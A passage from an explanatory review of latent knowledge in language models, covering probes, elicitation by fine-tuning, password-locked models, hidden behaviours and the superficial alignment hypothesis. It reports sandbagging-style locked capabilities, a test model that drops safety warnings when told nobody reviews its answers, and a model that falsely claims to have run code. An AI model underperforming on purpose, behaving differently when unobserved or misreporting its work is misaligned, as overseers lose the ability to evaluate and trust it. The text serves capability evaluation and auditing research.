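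Students also picked up an arbitrary rule from a teacher that had learned to answer in French whenever a question included a woman's name. After training on the teacher's probabilities for number sequences, students answered in French for 23.5% of questions with women's names and never for questions with men's names or no names. They also answered in French for 20% of questions with women's names that the teacher had never trained on. When students trained on text alone, the rule began to appear only after more than 3 million examples. Feng and colleagues found that the rule passed best at ranks 3 to 8, and not at all with full fine-tuning on the amount of data they used. A rule with a condition may need a more complex change to the weights than a favourite animal does.

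None of these experiments tested isolated facts, such as the birthplace of an invented person. Behrens and Zdeborová's student models recovered memorised labels they had never seen, but they learned from the teacher's outputs for the same task. A single fact affects few of a model's answers and may hardly change its probabilities for numbers, so it would probably be harder to pass on than a preference or a skill.

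## Measuring knowledge that the outputs do not show

A model's activations can hold more knowledge than its outputs show, as they did in the Apple experiment with coloured shapes. To measure how much more, researchers need a way to read the activations and a definition of knowledge that applies to both activations and outputs.

The usual way to read activations is with a probe. To build one that judges answers, researchers give a language model many questions, each followed by a proposed answer, and record the activations at one layer. If $h$ is that list of numbers, a linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the answer is correct:

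$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training the probe on labelled answers adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not the language model's weights. If the probe then accurately predicts whether new answers are correct, the activations must contain information related to correctness.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Instead of relying on a model's top answer, *Inside-Out* defines knowledge by how well the model ranks many answers to the same question. It pairs every correct answer with every plausible wrong one. For any method $S$ of scoring answers, the model's knowledge of the question is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

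$$K_S = \frac{\text{pairs with } S(\text{correct}) > S(\text{wrong})}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Random scores would give a $K$ of about 0.5, and a $K$ of 1 means perfect knowledge. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

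One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how Gemma 2, a model from Google, scored six candidate answers. Two are correct and four are wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
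|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The first score is the probability that the model writes the answer. "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so this score orders three of the eight pairs correctly. The second score comes from showing the model each answer and asking whether it is correct. "Volvo Buses" now ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count as a correct ordering. A third external score, which adjusts the first for the length of the answer, orders two of the eight pairs correctly. Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all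 the wrong ones. It gives "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465, which is slightly too low to pass a yes-or-no cutoff of 0.5, but the definition depends only on the order.

### What the probe found

*Inside-Out* tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a work's author, because such answers are hard to guess and each question has only one right answer. The researchers had each model write 1,000 answers to each question. The reference answer was missing for 64% of questions, so they added it. Another language model graded the answers.

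The probe had a higher average $K$ than all three external scores for every model and question type. On average, it beat the best external score by 40% in relative terms, which is like ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, which was already much better at judging answers than at writing them. The researchers suggest that differences in training or design caused this variation, but they tested neither.

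For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never written it. That share falls to 7.2% if we count only the questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. The probe is unlikely to have succeeded by luck, since the models wrote over 200 different answers, on average, to each question about a spouse.

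The practical benefit was smaller. When the models took the most probable token at each step, they answered 21.2% of questions correctly. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 raised this to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. Choosing the answer with the highest overall probability, which requires no probe, gave 22.3%. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the candidates, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%, because it could recognise some correct answers that the models had not generated.

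### Whether the probe reads knowledge or learns the task

A probe trained on labelled answers might do well because it has itself learned to judge answers, not because the model contains knowledge of which ones are right. With enough weights and examples, a probe could even memorise facts from its training data.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe can tell nouns from verbs. The researchers assign each word in the vocabulary a random category and train a second probe of the same design to predict it. The activations can't contain these made-up categories, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy minus the second's. If it is small, the first probe may have relied on irrelevant patterns, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).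 Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than larger ones with similar accuracy on parts of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this test because a control task gives "love" the same category everywhere, although in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task but not for the real one. Researchers now often design a control around the shortcut they suspect. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives all activations from the same position in a reasoning trace the same random label, to measure how much a probe gains from position alone.

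*Inside-Out* prevents memorisation more directly. Its probe was linear, and the researchers removed training questions that overlapped with the test, so the probe could not have learned the tested marriages or manufacturers from its labels. Training on 1,000 questions also worked nearly as well as training on 2,000, as one would expect if the probe was finding a pattern already present in the activations.

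A linear probe also seems unable to learn some tasks that the model can't do. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small Qwen3 model whether an ant would end up at a given position after a series of moves. They measured success with AUC, which resembles $K$ but pairs correct and wrong answers from different questions. As with $K$, 0.5 means guessing. A probe trained on the model's activations reached 0.70 with two or three moves, which the model could partly follow, but only 0.58 with four to six.

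Probes may also use the difficulty of the question as a shortcut. Many studies train probes to predict whether a model's answer will be right, and some questions are hard for every model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by predicting one model's success from another model's activations on the same question. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage over the other model's. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, they gave an advantage of about 5% in factual tasks and none in mathematics. Question difficulty can't explain the result in *Inside-Out*, however, because $K$ compares only answers to the same question.

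The wording of the answers is harder to rule out. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions to logical arguments, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. In one comparison, the text features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose one of four answers to each of 32 questions. It chose correctly 27 times, compared with 24 for a method that used only surface features and about 21 for chance. The probe's lead over the surface method was too small to be conclusive. However, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compared its probe with a baseline that used the words and lengths of questions and answers, and concluded that surface properties could not explain the probe's results.

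*Inside-Out* has no comparison of this kind. Its answers were short names, which leave less room for such cues than whole sentences do, but its probe's training examples may have added one. The correct examples were the model's most probable answers, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which makes odd answers more common. The probe may therefore have learned partly to favor well-formed names. It can't have learned only to favor probable answers, because it often favored one that the model never wrote.

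The controls show that the probe did not supply the facts itself, but they leave open whether all of the 40% gap comes from facts stored in the model. For example, a probe might favour a spouse whose name suits the person's nationality, a good guess based on the model's general knowledge of names. *LUMOS* (2026) objects that studies of model knowledge rarely check what was in a model's training data, and such a check would help separate remembered facts from good guesses.

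### Searching for truth without labels

If labels might teach a probe the task, one solution is to train it without any. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried this before the work on hidden facts. They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the activations for both. From each set they subtracted its average, to remove the difference due to the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. They then looked for a linear probe whose two probabilities of truth, $p^+$ and $p^-$, behaved as they should for a statement and its opposite:

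$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is lowest when the two probabilities sum to one. The second keeps the probe from giving every text a probability of 0.5, which would minimize the first term but be useless. A probe that gives the two texts 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05, while one that gives both 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, this method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own outputs were correct for 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels was correct for 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations apparently still differed between right and wrong answers when the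 model had begun to imitate the errors.

The method's loss stays the same if the probe swaps true and false, so Burns and colleagues used labels to choose the reading with the higher accuracy. They also describe a way to choose without labels.

A more serious problem is that properties other than truth also have opposites. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose a probe sets $p^+$ to 1 and $p^-$ to 0 for questions about animals, and does the reverse for all others. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, although the probe has learned nothing about truth.

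The proof shows only that such probes exist, not that training a linear probe will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The method's accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes perfectly separated the prompts by the added word instead. In another test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Standard methods for finding the main patterns in data behaved similarly. The training had found the most prominent feature, which in Burns and colleagues' original datasets often happened to be the correct answer.

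Labels solve this problem by tying the probe to correctness, so they are worth using despite the risk that the probe learns the task from them. Testing the probe on facts that were not in its training data guards against that risk better than removing the labels does.

### How much the outputs already contain

Knowledge is hidden only if it is missing from every possible external score, but a study can test only a few scores, and adding even one can make a large difference. Villuri and colleagues asked a small Qwen3 model whether the conclusion followed in each of 1,200 logical arguments, half of them valid. It answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its activations had an AUC of 0.964, but not all of this knowledge was hidden, because the gap between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.887. The gap always favoured "yes" but was larger for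 valid arguments.

Requiring a larger logit gap before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, the logit gap scored 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so access to the activations added almost nothing.

This criticism applies most strongly to studies that compare a probe with a model's final answers. *Inside-Out* already included the probability that the model judges an answer correct, which ranks answers the same way as the logit gap. A general bias towards "yes" also doesn't affect $K$, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change their order. The two studies may disagree because Villuri and colleagues put everything needed to judge an argument in the prompt, while *Inside-Out* asked for facts that the model had to recall. Ashuach and colleagues'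 results fit this explanation, since a model's own activations had an advantage for facts but not for mathematics.

The comparison in *Inside-Out* is still somewhat uneven, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the external scores were not trained on any. An external score that combined several output probabilities and was trained on the same labels might close part of the gap.

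Some researchers use "internal knowledge" more broadly. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on Classical Chinese and measured its perplexity, which is higher for text the model gives a lower probability, on descriptions of historical events. Perplexity was 2.39 times as high for invented events as for real ones, yet the model's answers did not express more doubt about unfamiliar topics. They call the difference in perplexity internal knowledge, but perplexity is calculated from the output probabilities, so this knowledge is external in *Inside-Out*'s terms.

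### When a stored fact counts as known

It seems odd to say that a model knows an answer it can't write in 1,000 attempts. One could argue that only the model and probe together know it, since somebody has to supply the right answer first and the probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) use only a model's answers to distinguish storing a fact from knowing it. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. They count it as known only if the model can answer four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, the model must answer both where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. In each case, more than half of the model's gradable attempts must be right.

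GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but when they answered without reasoning first, they failed the questions for about a quarter to a third of all the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Models also had more trouble producing answers to reversed questions than to direct ones, although they recognised both about equally well in multiple-choice tests.

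Calderon and colleagues suggest that seemingly hidden knowledge may come out only in the right context. Reasoning can sometimes provide that context. In models designed to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and far fewer of the facts they had not encoded.

In *Thinking to Recall*, a follow-up to *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps models answer questions that need no reasoning. With reasoning switched on, models found correct answers that they had almost never produced in 100 attempts without it. Some of the gain came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2%; writing the phrase once helped less. Related facts that the model recalled while reasoning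 contributed more. Giving the model a short list of these facts, without any statements that gave away the answer, produced most of the benefit even with reasoning switched off. But when the model invented some of the facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

These experiments show that a model's failure to answer under one kind of prompt is weak evidence that it can't use the fact. Because they used newer models than *Inside-Out* did, they leave open whether reasoning would recover the answers that paper's probe found. It seems clearest to call a fact "encoded" if a probe can find it, and "known" if the model can also use it in some ordinary way.

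Image models provide more direct evidence of an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small models to draw large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which the models had never seen. In some training runs, ordinary prompts began to work after about 8,000 steps, and in others they never did. But in every run, from about 6,000 steps, adding a "blue" component to the model's internal representation of the prompt produced small blue circles. Exaggerating the colour in the prompt worked from about the same point.

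Before that point, none of these methods worked, so the interventions were not simply producing the circles by themselves. Park and colleagues then put the prompt-processing part of a fully trained model into earlier versions of the same model. With this change, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same stage of training as the interventions. The model had apparently learned to combine size and colour before it learned to connect this ability to its prompts.

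After two million steps of training on photographs of celebrities, a model that had not seen women with hats still couldn't produce them from a prompt, but it could with an intervention. Park and colleagues caution that most of their evidence comes from simple artificial images. Still, a successful intervention is stronger evidence of an ability than a successful probe, because the model itself has to produce the picture.

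## How a little fine-tuning brings out latent abilities

Fine-tuning can reveal hidden abilities in language models, much as Park and colleagues' interventions did in image models. If a model fails at a task but succeeds after too little training to teach it the task, the ability must already have been in its weights. Researchers call this elicitation rather than teaching.

Bringing out a latent ability may take only a few examples and a little computing power, whereas teaching a new one usually takes much more data. This difference matters to anyone judging whether a model is dangerous, because tests that rely on ordinary prompts can miss an ability that a user with access to the weights could easily bring out.

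The argument depends on what counts as too little fine-tuning to teach a new ability. One can measure the amount of fine-tuning by the number of examples, the number of weights it changes, or the number of bits of information it could have added to the model.

### How much a small change can contain

Suppose a training set has 1,000 questions with answers of 400 tokens each. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, recording one token takes at most 17 bits, so the answers hold at most 6.8 million bits, or 850 kilobytes. They actually hold much less, because most tokens are easy to predict. A token that the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to record, which is 1 bit if $p$ is 0.5. At an average of 1 bit per token, the answers come to 50 kilobytes. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes, 280,000 times as much.

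Anyone who has the original model, the questions and the training program can rebuild the fine-tuned model from those 50 kilobytes. Any ability that the 50 kilobytes don't account for must come from what that person already had, mainly the original weights.

The number of changed weights also limits how much information fine-tuning can add. If training changes only 100 weights, chosen at random beforehand and stored with 32 bits each, it can add at most 3,200 bits, even with a million examples.

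Whether that is too little depends on the task. A few thousand bits can easily hold a short program for reversing a list, so a small change could in principle teach this from nothing. Solving maths problems written in English seems to need far more. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make this comparison precise. They define the complexity of a task $T$ as the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a given score $\delta$ on it. If the program can use a model's weights, $\theta$, without counting them towards its length, the complexity becomes

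$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples, or the values of some new weights. Nobody can calculate the minimum, but any working program gives an upper limit on it.

Three models that had been through only pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of 90 words of plain text, raised the score of the largest model, with 32 billion weights, to 72.2%. A different program, of 3,992 bits, raised a smaller model's BLEU score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4.

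As a check, Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied the same methods to a model with random weights. Its best score on GSM8K was 1.1%, while the pretrained version scored 67.6%, so the added material could not have supplied the ability by itself. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the random model reached 26.6%, presumably because a model can satisfy some of the instructions without understanding them. How much a small change can teach by itself may therefore depend on the task.

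### Abilities hidden behind a password

Nobody knows for certain which abilities are latent in most models, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities on purpose in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and badly when it didn't, then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

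For example, they hid the coding ability of a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights by training it to imitate a much weaker model whenever the password was missing. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", and many of the prompts without it contained decoys such as "Swordfish is quite stabby." They also locked models' ability to solve difficult maths problems, explain errors in code, and answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

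On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a long answer contains more information than a multiple-choice answer and is harder to memorise. A choice among four options carries at most 2 bits, so 300 choices carry at most 600 bits. If each token of a worked solution carries 1 bit, two solutions of 300 tokens each carry the same amount.

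The demonstrations also brought out abilities they did not cover. When one password protected both code and maths, training on either improved the other. Greenblatt and colleagues then gave each subject its own password and trained the model to answer badly if it got the password for the wrong subject. Fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one subject still recovered much of the ability in others, though the amount varied among MMLU subjects. The researchers suggest that a model may learn to answer correctly in general more easily than to answer correctly only in, say, biology. But the separate passwords also controlled performance less well, since models did better without the password, and worse with it, than when one password covered everything.

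In another version, a model gave good answers to maths problems in English and bad ones to problems written in Spanish with a different notation. A few good Spanish solutions were enough to restore its accuracy, even though the locking had included no good answers in Spanish. So few solutions could hardly have taught the maths, so they must have connected the Spanish problems to an ability the model already used in English.

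Poor demonstrations worked less well. When Greenblatt and colleagues used solutions written by Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but stayed below their own hidden level, however many solutions they trained on. They note that this weakens the evidence from a safety evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On explaining code errors, even good demonstrations left the locked model well below its hidden ability, probably because it could not imitate the reference explanations well. It recovered nearly all of that ability when trained on explanations from the strong model whose answers it had learned to give with the password.

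Even training on the weak model's bad answers slightly raised accuracy on two of the four tasks, so some of the recovery may come from disrupting the lock rather than from the content of the demonstrations. But this gain was small compared with the gain from good demonstrations.

These models are probably easier to unlock than models with naturally hidden abilities. In *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*, a blog post about the paper, Roger and Greenblatt point out that a locked model has practised giving good answers with the password, while a deliberately underperforming model might never have practised them. Such a model might also influence how it generalised from the demonstrations. The locks had also been added recently to models that already had the ability. In a test with tiny models that applied simple functions to lists of numbers, models locked from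 the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked by fine-tuning, which was still a small number.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with other methods on password-locked models and on a version designed to be harder to unlock. Fine-tuning worked best, and for writing code it was the only method that unlocked the harder version. According to a summary of the paper, showing the model examples in the prompt or writing the start of its answer worked fairly well, while changing its activations directly did not.

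### Training a few random weights

Researchers can also limit how many weights they train, rather than how many examples they use. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues trained only a random subset of the weights and measured how much of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one this closed. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. An S-shaped logistic curve described the relationship between the number of weights trained and the share of the gap closed. The pattern held across several task types, model sizes and model families.

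At 32 bits each, even 10,000 weights hold only 40 kilobytes. The result is more striking because the researchers chose the weights at random instead of looking for the ones that mattered most. But half of the gap in scores may not correspond to half of the ability. If a pretrained model produces the right answer but in a form that the test marks as wrong, learning the expected form could raise its score a great deal.

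### Distinguishing elicitation from teaching

The size of a training set or adapter shows how much a model could have learned, but not how much it did. To measure the latter, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a quantity called excess description length, or EDL:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

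Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the model's weights after training on $i-1$ examples. The loss $\ell$ is $-\log_2$ of the probability this model gives to the next correct answer, $y_i$. The sum is the number of bits needed to send all $n$ answers to someone who has the questions and an identical model, and trains it on each answer as it arrives. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples, so the subtracted term is the number of bits needed to send $n$ new answers using the finished model. The difference is the information from the training set that helps the model with new examples.

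If the answers are random, this difference is zero on average. With $k$ equally likely answers, each takes $\log_2 k$ bits before training, and new answers take just as many afterwards. The model may memorise the training set, but this doesn't help it predict new answers.

Two simple cases show how EDL can separate elicitation from teaching. Suppose a model can add, subtract, multiply and divide, but has no information about which operation a task requires. Given 6 and 2, it assigns equal probability to 8, 4, 12 and 3. The correct answer, 12, takes 2 bits to send and identifies the task as multiplication. The model then gets every later answer right, so its EDL stays at 2 bits however many examples follow.

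Now suppose another model has to learn 100 unrelated facts, each with four possible answers, and knows none of them. A fact takes 2 bits the first time it comes up and nothing after that. The examples come up at random, so some facts repeat while others remain unseen. After $n$ examples, the average EDL is

$$200\,(1 - 0.99^n) - 2n \times 0.99^n$$

| Examples | Choosing an operation: EDL | Per example | Learning 100 facts: EDL | Per example |
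|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 2 | 0.02 bits | 0.02 |
| 10 | 2 bits | 0.2 | 1.0 bits | 0.10 |
| 100 | 2 bits | 0.02 | 54 bits | 0.54 |
| 200 | 2 bits | 0.01 | 120 bits | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 2 bits | 0.002 | 200 bits | 0.20 |

The second model absorbs 100 times as much information in total. The information absorbed per example falls from the start when the model only has to choose an operation, but rises at first when it has to learn the facts, because each fact helps with only 1% of new questions.

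Donoway and colleagues report that real language models show the same two patterns on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In one experiment, they chose a task that a model had to be taught, but first trained the model on a skill the task required, such as multiplication. Learning the task then took 10 to 100 times less information, and the pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. Because they had added the skill themselves, they knew the model had it.

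EDL depends on the training method as well as the model, so comparisons are fair only if the method stays the same. Learning an answer format such as "The answer is 12" can produce an early burst of progress that resembles elicitation. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself.

The measure also doesn't distinguish between a model that already had an ability and one that merely had what it needed to learn it quickly. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, give a reason to doubt that there is a sharp line between the two. They used GSM8K and MMLU to test versions of OpenLLaMA models saved at different points in pretraining. With examples only in the prompt, the weaker versions did no better than guessing. Some of these did better after fine-tuning, and with more fine-tuning data, even weaker versions improved.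 Whether a model "has" the ability therefore depends partly on how much training one allows.

They used this pattern to predict when an ability would appear without fine-tuning, in some cases in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Success after fine-tuning can therefore be evidence of what a better model will be able to do, as well as of what the current one can do.

### Finding hidden tendencies

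Most language models can write an angry reply, but few do so unprompted. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) look for such tendencies, which appear only in unusual circumstances. They fine-tune one copy of a model on obvious examples of a behaviour while changing only a fraction of the weights in a LoRA adapter, usually 3–25%. They train another copy on the same examples using the whole adapter, then compare how strongly the two copies show the behaviour.

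Even 5% of an adapter is millions of weights in models of this size, which is plenty to teach a new behaviour. The method therefore needs a similar model as a control. If only one of the two learns the behaviour from a small part of the adapter, that model probably already had a tendency towards it.

In the best-controlled test, Kane and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in a hidden behaviour. In one pair, both models warned users about dangers, but one stopped when told in its instructions that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard techniques for exposing hidden behaviour failed to distinguish the models in each pair, but fine-tuning 5% of the weights revealed the difference for all five behaviours they tried.

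They then tested behaviours that nobody had added on purpose. After several turns of conversation, Google's Gemma 3 tends to write as if it were distressed, while comparable Qwen and OLMo models do not. Training 15–25% of the adapter made Gemma show this as strongly as training all of it, but was not enough for the other two. A Qwen3.6 model sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the adapter trained, it reached 64% of its full score on examples of this behaviour, but 0% on examples of lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs. An extensive search had found no prompts that produced either of these last two behaviours.

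The Qwen3.6 result is harder to interpret because some behaviours may be harder to learn than others. For instance, safety training might make a model slow to learn to recommend drugs, whether or not it has a hidden tendency to do so. Comparing two models on the same behaviour avoids this problem, although Gemma and Qwen differ in many other ways. The difference also disappears if too many weights are trainable, because then every model learns the behaviour. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour, and an auditor has to know what to look for before writing the examples.

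### Recovered facts and new ones

The argument from size is weaker for facts, because a small training set can contain many of them. The Human Phenotype Ontology is a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms in which each term has an arbitrary identifier, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. It has 18,961 terms, so specifying one takes about 14 bits. The 4,358 bits that took a model to 72.2% on maths problems could hold about 300 identifiers.

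In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights on 800 of these terms. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the right identifier for 2.8% of them, and after 20 passes through the training set, it did so for 71.9%. The training set included every identifier in the test, so the increase alone doesn't show whether the model recovered facts it already had or learned them during fine-tuning.

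Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi had sampled 50 answers per term from the original model and counted a fact as latent if at least one answer was right. The model then learned 98.4% of the latent facts, in an average of 2.9 passes, and 69.7% of the others, in an average of 11.4. Latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of how quickly the model learned a fact, even after the researchers allowed for how often terms and identifiers appeared in medical publications.

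But latent facts account for only a small part of the improvement. The percentages imply that the model had latent knowledge of only about 60 of the 800 terms, so about nine-tenths of the facts it learned were ones it had never got right in 50 attempts. Fine-tuning probably taught the model most of these, though some may have been weakly present already. If the model gave the right identifier a probability of 1%, far above chance, 50 samples would still miss it about 60% of the time.

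Facts left out of the training set give a cleaner test. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also trained the model on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, which catalogues what genes do, and tested it on 379 others that it had initially got wrong. It got 22 of these (5.8%) right at some point during training. Because the identifiers are arbitrary, training on some gives almost no information about the rest, so the model must have recovered most of these 22 facts from what it already knew. Nearly all of the 22 were among the 40 or so terms for which it had shown latent knowledge. Fine-tuning also did damage. Of 43 Gene Ontology terms that the model knew at the start, it got 24 wrong at some later point, and this was much more likely to happen with terms missing from the training set.

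This test works only if the held-out facts don't follow a pattern. *From memorization to generalization* reports that fine-tuning on gene names and their symbols carried over to unseen genes. A symbol often abbreviates the name, as TP53 does for "tumor protein p53", so a model can learn to construct symbols it has never memorised. Better answers about unseen genes could come from this newly learned rule rather than from facts the model already knew.

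### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Some researchers think fine-tuning generally works as it did in the password experiments. In a 2023 paper on a model called LIMA, Zhou and colleagues showed that 1,000 examples were enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant. They proposed what is known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training" and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. In related work that year, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models on one task, trained them back on another, and found that the changes made by fine-tuning were shallow and easy to undo.

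The main objection is that more training often continues to help. Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute this objection to Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025), who argued that if the abilities were already present, a few examples should bring a model close to its best performance, and on many tasks they don't. Chen and colleagues (2025) trained only a model's final layer, assuming this would be enough to bring out knowledge it already had. It wasn't enough for reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, so they concluded that fine-tuning adds more than superficial knowledge on those tasks.

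Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond by restating the hypothesis in terms of program length. In their version, a short program with access to a pretrained model can score highly on many complex tasks, though the last few points may need far more information. They reject Chen and colleagues' test because an ability can be present without being accessible through the final layer, and because other methods gave better scores with shorter programs.

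Their results support this version of the hypothesis, but they also show why the critics were not satisfied. The smallest model they tested, SmolLM3, reached its best score on GSM8K only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. That figure is probably a large overestimate of the information involved, since their biggest training set was only about 4 megabytes. The restated hypothesis is also easier to satisfy than the original, because it sets no maximum length for a program to count as superficial, and it allows later training to add new abilities as well as bring out old ones.

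Companies now give their models much more training after pretraining than LIMA received. For SmolLM3, this training raised the best score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get on GSM8K from 58.4% to 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits then brought little further benefit. The later training therefore seems to have improved the model's mathematical ability and made it much easier to reach, although the training data included GSM8K's own practice problems, which could explain part of both effects.

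The gain from later training also depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares pretrained models with the best fine-tuned models built with similar amounts of computation. The pretrained models were already close to the best on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge, but well behind on hard maths problems and on following instructions. The hypothesis provides a good explanation for the instruction-following gap, because following instructions is largely a matter of style and format. The maths gap could reflect either latent ability or new learning, and we can't tell which from test scores alone.

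## Whether reinforcement learning reveals abilities or creates them

Much of the training after pretraining is now reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each one, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the code. Training then makes the answers that passed more likely. Nobody shows the model a worked solution, so any improvement must come from what it could already do or from what it discovers during this training.

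### What a reward can strengthen

The most common algorithm, GRPO, compares a model's answers to the same problem with one another. If $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, answer $i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

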